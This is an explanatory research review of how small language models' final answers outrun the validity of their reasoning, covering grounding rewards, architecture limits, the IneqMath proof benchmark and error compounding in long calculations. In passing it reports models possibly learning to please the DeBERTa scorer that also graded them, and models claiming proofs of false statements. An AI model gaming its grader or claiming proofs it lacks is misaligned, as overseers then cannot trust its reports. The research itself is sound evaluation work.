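After imitation alone, the Llama models had slightly better grounding than the Qwen models. After reinforcement learning, Qwen was far ahead among the smallest models and almost level with Llama among the largest. The architectures stayed the same throughout, so architecture alone can't determine which family does better, though it could still influence how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy suggest that the cause may be Qwen's pretraining data or its larger token vocabulary. The smallest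 Qwen model is also larger than the smallest Llama model, with 1.5B parameters compared to 1B.

Answer scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, barely reflect these differences in grounding. Llama 1B has a slightly higher answer score than Qwen 1.5B, although its grounding is much worse. The two 3B models have the same answer score but very different grounding. Training affected grounding more than model family did. Removing the grounding reward lowered the grounding score from 0.977 to 0.117 for Qwen 7B and from 0.972 to 0.031 for Llama 8B, while the answer scores hardly changed.

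A trace can be well grounded and still be invalid because its conclusion doesn't follow from its steps. Suppose a question asks which team won the most games. A model could write that Team B won 12, cite the correct cells and answer "Team B", even though Team A won 15. Reinforcement learning also shortened the traces, in some models to a single step, and a step that only restates a cell can score highly on grounding with almost no reasoning.

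DeBERTa supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the models may have learned to write what DeBERTa scores highly. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy argue that the collapse without the grounding reward is evidence against this, but a model that had only learned to get high DeBERTa scores would also lose them without that reward. They call for a human evaluation to check the scores.

### What an architecture can compute in one pass

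Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 have similar architectures, but some other small models work differently. In a standard transformer, a mechanism called attention gives the model access to stored information about every earlier token, so memory use grows with the text. Linear recurrent networks, which include state-space models such as Mamba, keep a fixed amount of information, called the state, and update it with each token. They need less memory for long texts, but the state's fixed size limits what they can do. Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones.

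A fixed-size state limits recall. A state of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so it can't store every possible list of 101 yes-or-no entries. If the model later needs a particular entry, it will sometimes recall the wrong value. Attention avoids this problem because the model can look the entry up.

Another limit concerns state tracking, which means following a situation through a series of changes, such as keeping track of a ball hidden under one of several cups as the cups are swapped. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) explains why some fixed-state layers can do this and others can't. Suppose the state holds the numbers (3, 1) and the next instruction is to swap them. A Mamba layer can only scale each number separately, so it has no direct way to swap them.

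DeltaNet, another kind of recurrent layer, can mix the numbers. It multiplies the state by a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number that the model sets for each token. With k = (1, −1)/√2, the result depends on β:

- With β = 1, both rows of the matrix are (½, ½). It turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), which loses the information about which number came first.
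- With β = 2, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The matrix turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), which is the swap.

The original DeltaNet kept β below 1. Letting β approach 2 gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue, so it can flip the sign of the difference between two numbers (here from 2 to −2) while keeping their sum.

Standard transformers have the same difficulty with state tracking as Mamba. Both can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which covers what circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute. Tracking swaps among five objects is one of the hardest problems in the class NC¹, where the number of layers may grow slowly with the length of the input. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track a series of swaps of any length in one pass. DeltaNet with the larger β can do this. Merrill and colleagues also prove that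 a hybrid can solve a problem that requires both tracking and recall, which neither kind of layer can solve alone.

These limits apply when a model computes its answer without writing any steps. A transformer that writes down the arrangement after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. The theory therefore doesn't imply that transformers will write invalid traces or that hybrids will write valid ones.

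### Controlled comparisons of architectures

No controlled comparison of architectures appears to have measured how often small language models give a correct answer with a fully valid trace. Most such studies measure only final answers or how well a model predicts existing text.

The closest study is an experiment with very small models on artificial tasks. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts, such as people's heights, and on worked traces for questions such as who is the tallest of three people. Because they generated the facts themselves, they could check every answer and every trace automatically. They also measured the validity gap, which they call the unfaithfulness gap.

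On questions about people who had not appeared in the worked traces, the transformer got 96% of answers and 95% of traces right. A Mamba model with the same number of parameters, trained on the same traces, did not generalize to these questions. This is some evidence that architecture affects whether a model can learn from traces. But Pengmei and colleagues tracked the validity gap during training only for transformers. The gap would also be of little use for a model that fails the task, because such a model gives few correct answers to examine.

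Their transformer results also show that the gap can change while the architecture stays fixed. Early in training it was near zero, because the model could get neither the answers nor the traces right. It widened as the model found shortcuts to the answers, then closed as the traces caught up. The result of comparing two architectures could therefore depend on when training stopped.

The best-matched comparison at a realistic size is between Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill and colleagues replaced three of every four attention layers with a version of DeltaNet and kept the training data and recipe nearly the same. The hybrid reached the transformer's score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens. After both models trained on long reasoning traces, the hybrid led on knowledge but trailed slightly on mathematics.

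| Answer accuracy after training on reasoning traces | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9% | 80.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 55.2% |

The hybrid did not get more mathematics problems right, despite its greater theoretical power. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the reasoning data, which the institute had developed for the transformer, suited the hybrid less well. The hybrid's scores were also sensitive to its software settings. Neither explanation has much to do with what the layers can compute in principle.

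Results on artificial tasks that isolate tracking and recall match the theory well. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to predict the results of short programs. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed near 100%. Without the larger β, the hybrid's accuracy on 128 swaps fell to 36%. In recalling one entry from a list of 128, the recurrent network was only 68% accurate, while the hybrid made no mistakes.

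Traces of the same pattern appear in ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) measured how well the two 7B Olmo models predicted each next token. The hybrid was better overall, especially on nouns, verbs and other content words, but its advantage nearly vanished where the text repeated an earlier phrase. In separate tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person or object had which property, while the transformer was better at closing brackets. Better tracking might reduce mistakes in a model's own reasoning, but the study tested predictions of text that the models had not written.

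Looped models pass the text through the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes controlled tests of this design on nested arithmetic problems that the model had to answer immediately. On the hardest version, a three-layer transformer scored 11.0%, and the same design looped four times scored 92.2%. An ordinary 12-layer transformer, which does about as much computation as the looped model, scored 34.8%. Looping did not increase the models' capacity to store facts, which was about 2 bits per parameter either way.

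This bears on whether larger models reason better mainly because they know more. In these tests, the number of parameters determined how many facts a model could store, while repeated computation helped it combine them. But the repeated computation happens inside the model, without written steps to grade, and remains largely unexplored according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026).

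The most relevant evidence on mixtures of experts is a negative result. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) fine-tuned four models on the same worked traces for a puzzle in which symbols stand for digits. Solving it requires trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends. A hybrid mixture of experts, two dense transformers and a transformer mixture of experts each solved at most 5% of the puzzles. The transformers did no better than the hybrid, which does not support Patel's earlier suspicion that the hybrid's state-space layers caused its failure.

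The result rules out the state-space layers as the sole cause of failure on this puzzle. It doesn't show that architecture is unimportant in general, because differences between the models are hard to detect when all four nearly always fail. The models were also pretrained differently, and two of them have more than 20 billion parameters.

Patel checked individual lines of reasoning but did not compare architectures. In 100 traces, the arithmetic was correct on 97% to 100% of lines, depending on the type of line, but the conclusion about whether to keep or reject a possibility was correct only 16% to 57% of the time. In one trace, the model needed a product ending in 4, correctly wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and then concluded that nothing matched. When Patel revealed which digit each symbol stood for, removing the need to search, the hybrid's accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. For this model,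 the search was a much greater obstacle than the arithmetic.

The two Olmo models would suit a direct test of whether architecture affects validity, because their weights are public, their training is closely matched, and both write long traces. Researchers could give them the same questions and look for the first invalid step in each trace, as Molfese and colleagues did for ReTraceQA.

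## IneqMath: larger models find more answers but hardly more valid solutions

As models grew, the validity gap narrowed on commonsense questions, which need only a few short steps, but widened in most comparisons on Olympiad inequalities, which need a proof. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on IneqMath, a set of 200 new problems. Larger models usually found more correct answers, but only two of the 29 gave fully valid solutions to more than 10% of the problems.

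### From a proof to a checkable answer

A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so Sheng and colleagues used two types of inequality problem that have one. In bound problems, the model must find the largest or smallest constant that keeps an inequality true. For example, instead of proving that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b, the model would find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds, which is 2. In relation problems, the model must choose which sign belongs between two expressions, with "none of the above" as an option.

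Olympiad medalists wrote the test problems to make it unlikely that models had seen them in training. A separate group of experts checked the problems. Always giving the most common answer would score 18%.

One problem in the paper is to find the smallest C such that x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C for all x, y and z between 0 and 1. For any given x, the left side is largest when y = 0 and z = 1 (or the reverse), which leaves x²(1 − x). This peaks at 4/27 when x = 2/3, so C = 4/27.

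A model's solution to this problem also ends with 4/27, but only by accident. The model wrongly set y and z to 1 "without loss of generality", which left −x(1 − x)². It found that this expression has a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27, then dropped the minus sign and answered 4/27. If the first step had been right, the answer would have been 0. The number matches because x(1 − x)² is the mirror image of x²(1 − x), so both peak at the same value.

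To catch solutions like this, Sheng and colleagues used five language-model judges. One compares the final answer with the key. The other four each look for one type of flaw:

- **Toy cases:** the solution tries a few particular values, such as a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, and concludes that the inequality always holds.
- **Logical gaps:** the solution makes an important claim without support, such as "a numerical check confirms the minimum" with no numbers.
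- **Approximations:** the solution calculates with a rounded value, such as 1.414 for √2, where the argument needs the exact one.
- **Calculation errors:** the arithmetic is wrong. The judge extracts the sums and writes Python code to check them.

A solution counts toward end-to-end accuracy (E) only if it passes all five judges. IneqMath splits the checking among specialized judges because a single judge that looked for everything often disagreed with human markers. The specialized judges still make mistakes (the logical-gap judge accepted the 4/27 solution), and none of them checks difficult algebra.

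### More answers, about as many valid solutions

Sheng and colleagues found that answer accuracy rises steadily with model size, while end-to-end accuracy stays almost flat. The table gives six of their results, from the first half of 2025. R1-distilled models are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1.

| Model | A | E | Valid solutions out of 200 | A − E | E/A |
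|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 3.0% | 6 | 32.0 points | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.0% | 2.5% | 5 | 39.5 points | 6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 40.5% | 5.0% | 10 | 35.5 points | 12% |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 53.5% | 3.5% | 7 | 50.0 points | 7% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 12 | 65.5 points | 8% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 42 | 16.0 points | 57% |

Qwen2.5-72B has about ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 14 more problems correctly but produced one fewer valid solution, so its validity gap is wider.

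Reasoning training also seems to add more correct answers than valid solutions. Grok 3 mini, a reasoning model, answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, compared with 54.5% for xAI's chat model Grok 3, but its end-to-end accuracy was only 2.5 points higher. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are a closer comparison because they have the same size and developer, though only QwQ is a reasoning model. QwQ answered 18 more problems correctly but produced only one more valid solution (four versus three).

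The step checks suggest that QwQ gained so little because its solutions had fewer logical gaps but relied much more on rounded decimals, and either flaw is enough to fail a solution. QwQ passed the logical gap check on 29.5% of solutions, compared with 3.0% for the Coder model, but passed the approximation check on only 21.0%, compared with 90.5%.

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest exception, with valid solutions for more than half of its correct answers. The smaller o4-mini also did fairly well, with 65.0% of answers correct and 15.5% of solutions fully valid. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so these results can't show whether size or training made the difference.

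### What a low floor can hide

Each of the 200 problems is worth half a percentage point, so the two Qwen2.5 models' scores of 3.0% and 2.5% correspond to six and five valid solutions. With counts this low, the true rate for either model could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The test is too small to tell whether the larger model is twice as likely as the smaller one to write a valid solution, or half as likely.

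The result is also close to what we would expect if the same share of correct answers had valid solutions in both models. That share was 9% for the smaller model, which would have given the larger model about seven valid solutions, and it had five. Both models clearly had far more correct answers than valid solutions, but the data are weak evidence that size makes no difference to validity.

For the smallest models, the floor is zero. The official IneqMath leaderboard includes several of them.

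| Model | A | E |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0% | 5.5% |

All the Llama and Gemma models had answer accuracy below the 18% that a model would get by always giving the most common answer. None of their solutions was valid, so their validity gap equals their answer accuracy. The gap grows from 11.0 points for Llama 3B to 14.5 for Llama 8B, but this increase is weak evidence about their reasoning.

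The R1-distilled Qwen models do show an effect of size. The 1.5B model produced one valid solution and the 14B model produced ten, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of solutions without a logical gap rose from 6% to 21%. Size may therefore matter when a model is too small to write a proof at all, even if it matters less between 7B and 72B.

Qwen3-4B gave 88 correct answers and 11 valid solutions, at least matching the much larger Qwen2.5-72B on both counts. The most likely reason is its newer training recipe. *MHA-RAG* (2025) reports a higher answer accuracy for Qwen3-4B, 65%, but this was on the development problems, which include those that the experts found too easy for the test. In the same experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on IneqMath's training problems raised its accuracy on relation problems from 12% to 26%. Always choosing the most common sign would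 also score 26% on the test set, so the model may have learned little more than which sign is most common.

### Why a correct bound doesn't require a proof

Finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b takes two arguments. Setting a = b = 1 gives 2 ≥ C, so C can't be more than 2. Other values of a and b might still require a smaller C. To rule that out, a solver can expand (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, which is true because squares are never negative, to get a + b ≥ 2√(ab).

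The first argument is enough to get the correct answer, but only the second proves it. A model that only tests a = b = 1 would pass the answer check but fail the toy-case check.

This kind of guess often works because olympiad inequalities tend to reach their limit at simple points, such as where all the variables are equal. One of the paper's examples is to find the smallest C such that abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C for positive numbers a, b, c, d and e that add up to 5. o4-mini based its answer on the claim that the problem's symmetry forces the numbers to be equal at the maximum. Setting them all to 1 gives C = 5, which is correct.

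But symmetry doesn't guarantee this. If a and b are non-negative and add up to 2, the expression a² + b² is also symmetric, but it equals 2 when both are 1 and has its maximum, 4, when one is 2 and the other is 0. To justify its answer, o4-mini needed an argument that also covered unequal numbers.

A larger model may be better at choosing which values to try or at recognizing a familiar problem. Either ability raises answer accuracy without supplying the missing half of the argument, so answers can improve without logical gaps becoming rarer. On average, 85.0% of a model's solutions failed the logical-gap check and 59.7% failed the toy-case check, while only 26.9% failed the approximation check and 6.8% failed the calculation check. Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy on the IneqMath leaderboard, 76.0%, but 86% of its solutions failed the logical-gap check and only 8.0% were valid overall.

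Some of these gaps may be in the write-up rather than the reasoning. Several commercial models hide their full reasoning and show only a shorter solution, so the judges can't see a step that a model worked out but omitted. Such a solution would still fail as a proof, but more complete writing might fix it.

### Longer budgets, hints and self-critique

Sheng and colleagues limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens by default, which probably cut some of them off before they could answer. With this limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the problems correctly. Yet 88.5% of its solutions passed the toy-case check and all of them passed the approximation check, probably because an unfinished solution contains less that could be marked wrong. The leaderboard later added results with higher limits.

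| Model | A / E at 10,000 tokens | A / E at 30,000 or 40,000 tokens | A − E, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.0% / 21.0% | 72.0% / 37.0% | 16.0 → 35.0 |
| GPT-5 | 36.5% / 28.0% | 66.5% / 47.0% | 8.5 → 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% / 6.0% | 68.0% / 43.5% | 1.0 → 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.5% / 12.0% | 73.0% / 15.5% | 20.5 → 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 12.0% / 4.5% | 73.0% / 9.5% | 7.5 → 63.5 |
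| o1 | 62.5% / 8.0% | 68.0% / 7.5% | 54.5 → 60.5 |

The gap between correct answers and valid solutions widened for all six models, so o3's gap at 10,000 tokens was small partly because of the limit. Even at 40,000 tokens, though, about half of o3's correct answers had valid solutions. The two DeepSeek models gained dozens of correct answers but few valid solutions, while Gemini gained many of both. Extra tokens give a model time to finish, but whether its solution is valid seems to depend on its training.

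The usual low limit on output length probably had little effect on the comparison of Qwen2.5-7B and 72B, since neither produces the very long traces typical of reasoning models. It is a bigger concern for the R1-distilled models.

Hints can help when they suit the problem. On 200 training problems, Sheng and colleagues gave models the theorems that the dataset's annotations mark as relevant, and end-to-end accuracy rose by up to 11 points, the gain for o3-mini. In a separate test on 40 problems, they gave models the theorems that appear most often in the training set, whether or not they applied. Grok 3 mini, o3-mini and o4-mini then produced fewer valid solutions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced more.

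The paper's example of a successful hint contains a mistake. For a triangle whose sides a, b and c add up to 3, the task is to find the largest C such that a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ C. Given a theorem about averages as a hint, o4-mini correctly showed that a² + b² + c² ≥ 3 and abc ≤ 1. It then concluded that the whole expression is at least 3 + 4/3 = 13/3. That step would need abc to be at least 1, but o4-mini had shown that it is at most 1. The answer is right, and the paper presents the solution as rigorous. If the judges accepted other solutions like this one, the gain from hints is smaller than it looks.

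Adding one or three worked examples to the prompt made less difference, usually changing end-to-end accuracy by less than 2 points, according to the IneqMath project page. It also tended to lower answer accuracy, which fell from 62.5% to 53.0% for o1 with three examples.

One round of critiquing and revising its own solutions to 40 problems raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's end-to-end accuracy from 43% to 48%, or about two problems. Advani, however, found that self-critique usually made reasoning worse in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both results may be right, because a critique helps only if the model can recognize a gap and fill it.

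For example, o4-mini revised a solution to a problem that asked for the largest C such that (a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² ≥ C for all positive a and b that add up to 1. The first solution argued from symmetry that the minimum is at a = b = 1/2 and claimed, without doing the calculation, that the second derivative confirmed this. The model's critique identified both problems. It then calculated the second derivative of (x + 1/x)², which is 2 + 6/x⁴ and therefore always positive, so the curve bends upward everywhere and has only one minimum. Both solutions gave 25/2, so the improvement would not change answer accuracy.

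### Later results for whole proofs

The 2025 scores are now mostly out of date. In February 2026, GPT-5 led the IneqMath leaderboard with 47.0% of its solutions fully valid, but the newest models listed were from August 2025. Scores on other proof tests have since risen much further. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system of large models that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing, checking and revising proofs in ordinary language.

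Even among strong models, a higher score on final answers doesn't always come with a higher score on proofs. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-v4-Pro on competition problems with a final answer (78.3% against 76.1%) but lower on olympiad proofs (47.0% against 60.7%). The researchers also asked models to prove false statements, made by altering results from recent papers. Opus 4.6 avoided claiming a proof in only 4.5% of cases, compared with 71.7% for GPT-5.5.

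The most useful later evidence on small models comes from Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*. They compared three sizes of Qwen3 reasoning models on olympiad problems with a final answer and on two sets of proof problems. They also trained a 4B model, QED-Nano, to write proofs. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs and could give partial credit.

| Model | Answers | Proofs, IMO-ProofBench | Proofs, ProofBench |
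|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.8% | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.0% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 70.5% | 34.1% | 33.7% |
| QED-Nano 4B, imitation only | 57.5% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| QED-Nano 4B, after reinforcement learning | 67.5% | 40.0% | 44.9% |

Proof scores rise with size here, by about two thirds from 4B to 235B, while answer accuracy rises by about a quarter. This supports the suspicion that IneqMath scores were too low to show an effect of size, since partial credit can reflect progress that all-or-nothing scoring misses. However, the two larger models are mixtures of experts, so size is not the only difference. The answers and proofs also come from different problems, so the difference between their scores is not a validity gap.

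Training made more difference than size. Qu and colleagues first trained the 4B model to imitate 7,500 proofs from DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model. The 4B model's score on IMO-ProofBench nearly doubled, while its answer accuracy rose by less than 2 points. They then used reinforcement learning to reward proofs according to detailed marking schemes, which gave points for intermediate results and deducted points for common errors. The finished model outscored the 235B model on both sets of proofs but was slightly behind it on answer accuracy.

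A human evaluator who read some of the proofs mostly agreed with Gemini's grades. The evaluator found that the original 4B model often used circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, and attributed this to the model's heavy training on final answers. Nomos-1, a 30B model trained to write proofs, answered fewer problems correctly than the original 4B model (49.0% against 55.8%) but scored about twice as high on IMO-ProofBench.

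Computer-checked proofs don't need a human or model to grade them, because an invalid step makes the whole proof fail. In 2025, the best specialized prover listed on the IneqMath project page proved only 14.0% of the problems in Lean, a language for writing such proofs, with 32 attempts at each.

Small models can also do well when each step has a simple form and a search program guides them. *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) trained a 0.6B model to suggest basic inequalities that cancel parts of a larger one until nothing is left to prove. With a search over its suggestions, the model proved 85% of the test problems, while GPT-5.5 proved 1 of 60. This shows that 0.6 billion parameters can be enough to produce complete proofs on a narrow task, but not that the small model reasons better in general, because GPT-5.5 had neither the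 special training nor the search.

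## Long chains of simple steps: how small errors accumulate

Models often fail on olympiad inequalities because one step is hard to justify. A long calculation can fail even when every step is easy, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Recent tests of such calculations measure how many steps models of different sizes complete before making a mistake, and whether reasoning training helps.

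### The compounding formula

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from an idealised case in which a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and never repairs a mistake. The model then gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. The chance of a perfect run falls to one half at the length H where pᴴ = 0.5, so H = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

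| Accuracy per step | Length at which half of runs are perfect | Chance of 100 perfect steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so making errors ten times rarer makes the chain about ten times longer. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% has this effect, but raises the score on a single-step test by less than one point. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

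pᵗ is the chance that every step is right, so it is close to end-to-end accuracy (E). In a running total, one wrong step nearly always makes the final answer wrong, so E almost equals answer accuracy (A) and the validity gap is close to zero. The gap can be larger only if the model corrects a mistake or a second mistake cancels it. Such tests therefore measure how long a model stays right better than they measure the gap.

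The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs them. The last assumption is often close to true. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), Wu, Kapur and colleagues put artificial errors into worked traces and trained models to recognize and correct them. The models did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and when they caught their own mistakes, they often repeated them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, also concludes that self-correction without outside feedback does not reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse.

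The assumption that errors are independent is a worse approximation. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, a large model, compute MD5, a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit number. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four numbers from each call to the next. Pai and Xian point out that 99% accuracy per call would give a correct result only 14% of the time, yet the model succeeded in 21 of 34 completed runs, or 62%. That rate is still consistent with the formula if accuracy per call was about 99.75%. But the failures were not scattered at random, since seven long runs skipped exactly the same stretch, rounds 40 to 47 of 64.

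Pai and Xian's 62% success rate excludes another 71 runs that never produced an answer, some of which were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the rate to 20%.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the correct replies to those three words are 88, 57 and −7.

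Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is more lenient and measures only whether the latest update was right, given the model's previous total. If a model replies 58 instead of 57 and then replies −6, its total is wrong, but the second update counts as correct because it follows from 58.

The researchers tested four Qwen3 models (4B, 8B, 14B and 32B) and three Gemma 3 models (4B, 12B and 27B) on 100 sequences each, with no written reasoning allowed. All except the two 4B models were nearly perfect on the first turn. In both families, the larger models went more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made one in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Reaching it in 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so first-turn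 accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on later turns.

This result isolates the effect of model size better than ReTraceQA's commonsense results do. The prompt includes the dictionary, so the larger models' advantage here can't come from knowing more facts.

The reason larger models do better is less clear. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given each number and added it to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the number up, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining lookup with addition. Sinha and colleagues also considered whether larger models contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over many answers from Gemma 3 12B, but the vote helped only slightly.

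Some of the measured failures are formatting errors. The reply had to contain a single number between two tags, but Qwen3-8B often wrote the whole calculation there, such as "39 + 51 = 90", which counted as wrong. Sinha and colleagues describe the overall rate of format errors, around 10%, as low. However, an independent 10% risk at every turn would leave fewer than half of the runs free of format errors after seven turns. More runs would stay free of them if the same few runs produced most of the errors.

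### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the idealised model. One possible cause is the growing length of the text. Another is that a model's mistakes, once in the text, make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which shows the effect of length. This drop was smaller in larger models, and some with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy fell further as more errors were put into the history, even in the largest models without thinking.

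This is probably because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and after a list full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is plausible. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which usually helps but would not help here.

A model can also carry a wrong number forward without making any new mistake, which is different from self-conditioning. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, with thinking switched off. For each record, the model had to raise a counter by one, add two numbers, copy a code and flag codes that had appeared before. The model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's past replies so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count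 before every record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

The same ledger shows why a single value of p can mislead. While the counter was perfect, the model got the sum or the code wrong in about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout. It made mistakes in flagging repeated codes in about 0.2% of steps before step 200 and 1.1% afterwards. Inserting irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in all 20 runs but had little visible effect on the sums.

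Larger models were better at flagging repeats. After step 173, the error rate was 1.3% per step for Qwen3-8B and 0.16% for Qwen3-14B. By the compounding formula, half of all runs would contain such an error within about 53 steps for the 8B model and about 430 for the 14B. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs at 4B, in none at 8B or 14B, and in two at 32B, so it did not improve steadily with size.

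Serval's counter stayed accurate where Sinha and colleagues' running sum failed, probably because adding one requires no lookup and hardly any arithmetic. A chain's length alone is therefore a poor predictor of its difficulty.

Self-conditioning also appears to occur outside such artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed agent runs from three benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. The estimates rely on other people's notes, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the controlled evidence is also limited because it comes from edited histories, with no environment for an error to change. If an agent has paid the wrong supplier, for example, deleting the payment from its history would not bring the money back.

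### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, so the models wrote a reasoning trace before each reply. Accuracy at turn 100 then stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Under the paper's definition of turn accuracy, a correct update to a wrong total counts as accurate, so this result does not mean that the models repaired the total.

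The researchers suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at the task more than to continue the text. Or earlier turns may influence the models less because the software deletes each trace after the reply.

Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop them from making more mistakes when the history contained errors. But this comparison doesn't isolate reasoning training, because Gemma is a different model family and its old traces had to stay in the history. Without them, the models stopped writing new ones.

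Other results suggest that a shorter history does help. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns, which works here because each total depends only on the previous one. *LEAD* (2026) found that, on longer puzzles, isolating individual steps mattered more for reliability than shortening the context.

Pai and Xian found that success on the MD5 task collapsed when they removed gpt-oss-120b's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same text into the model's visible replies did not bring the success rate back up. One possible reason the running-sum task differed is that each of its replies contains everything the next turn needs, whereas the MD5 task requires the model to rearrange four numbers between calls.

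When asked to check its earlier totals, Gemma 3 improved in the early turns, but the extra writing used up its context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

Model size still matters when models write out their reasoning. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models could handle two words per turn with written reasoning, but none could without it, partly because Qwen3 again wrote its working inside the answer tags. With reasoning, larger models lasted longer than smaller ones at ten words per turn.

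### Logical chains of 128 steps

Against this background, a result in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) looks surprising. The study tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random labels in place of the letters. Each prompt stated the first item as a fact and asked whether the last was True, False or Indeterminate. At 128 steps, all five of the smaller instruction-tuned models answered all 20 questions correctly.

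Among the smaller reasoning models, only DeepSeek's R1-distilled Llama-8B fell clearly below the paper's 95% threshold, with 14 of 20 correct. Gemma 4 E2B and R1-distilled Qwen-7B met it exactly, each with 19 of 20 correct.

The clean chains are a weak test, however, because the correct answer was always True, so a model that always replied "True" would have scored 100%. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 output tokens, far too few to write out 128 steps.

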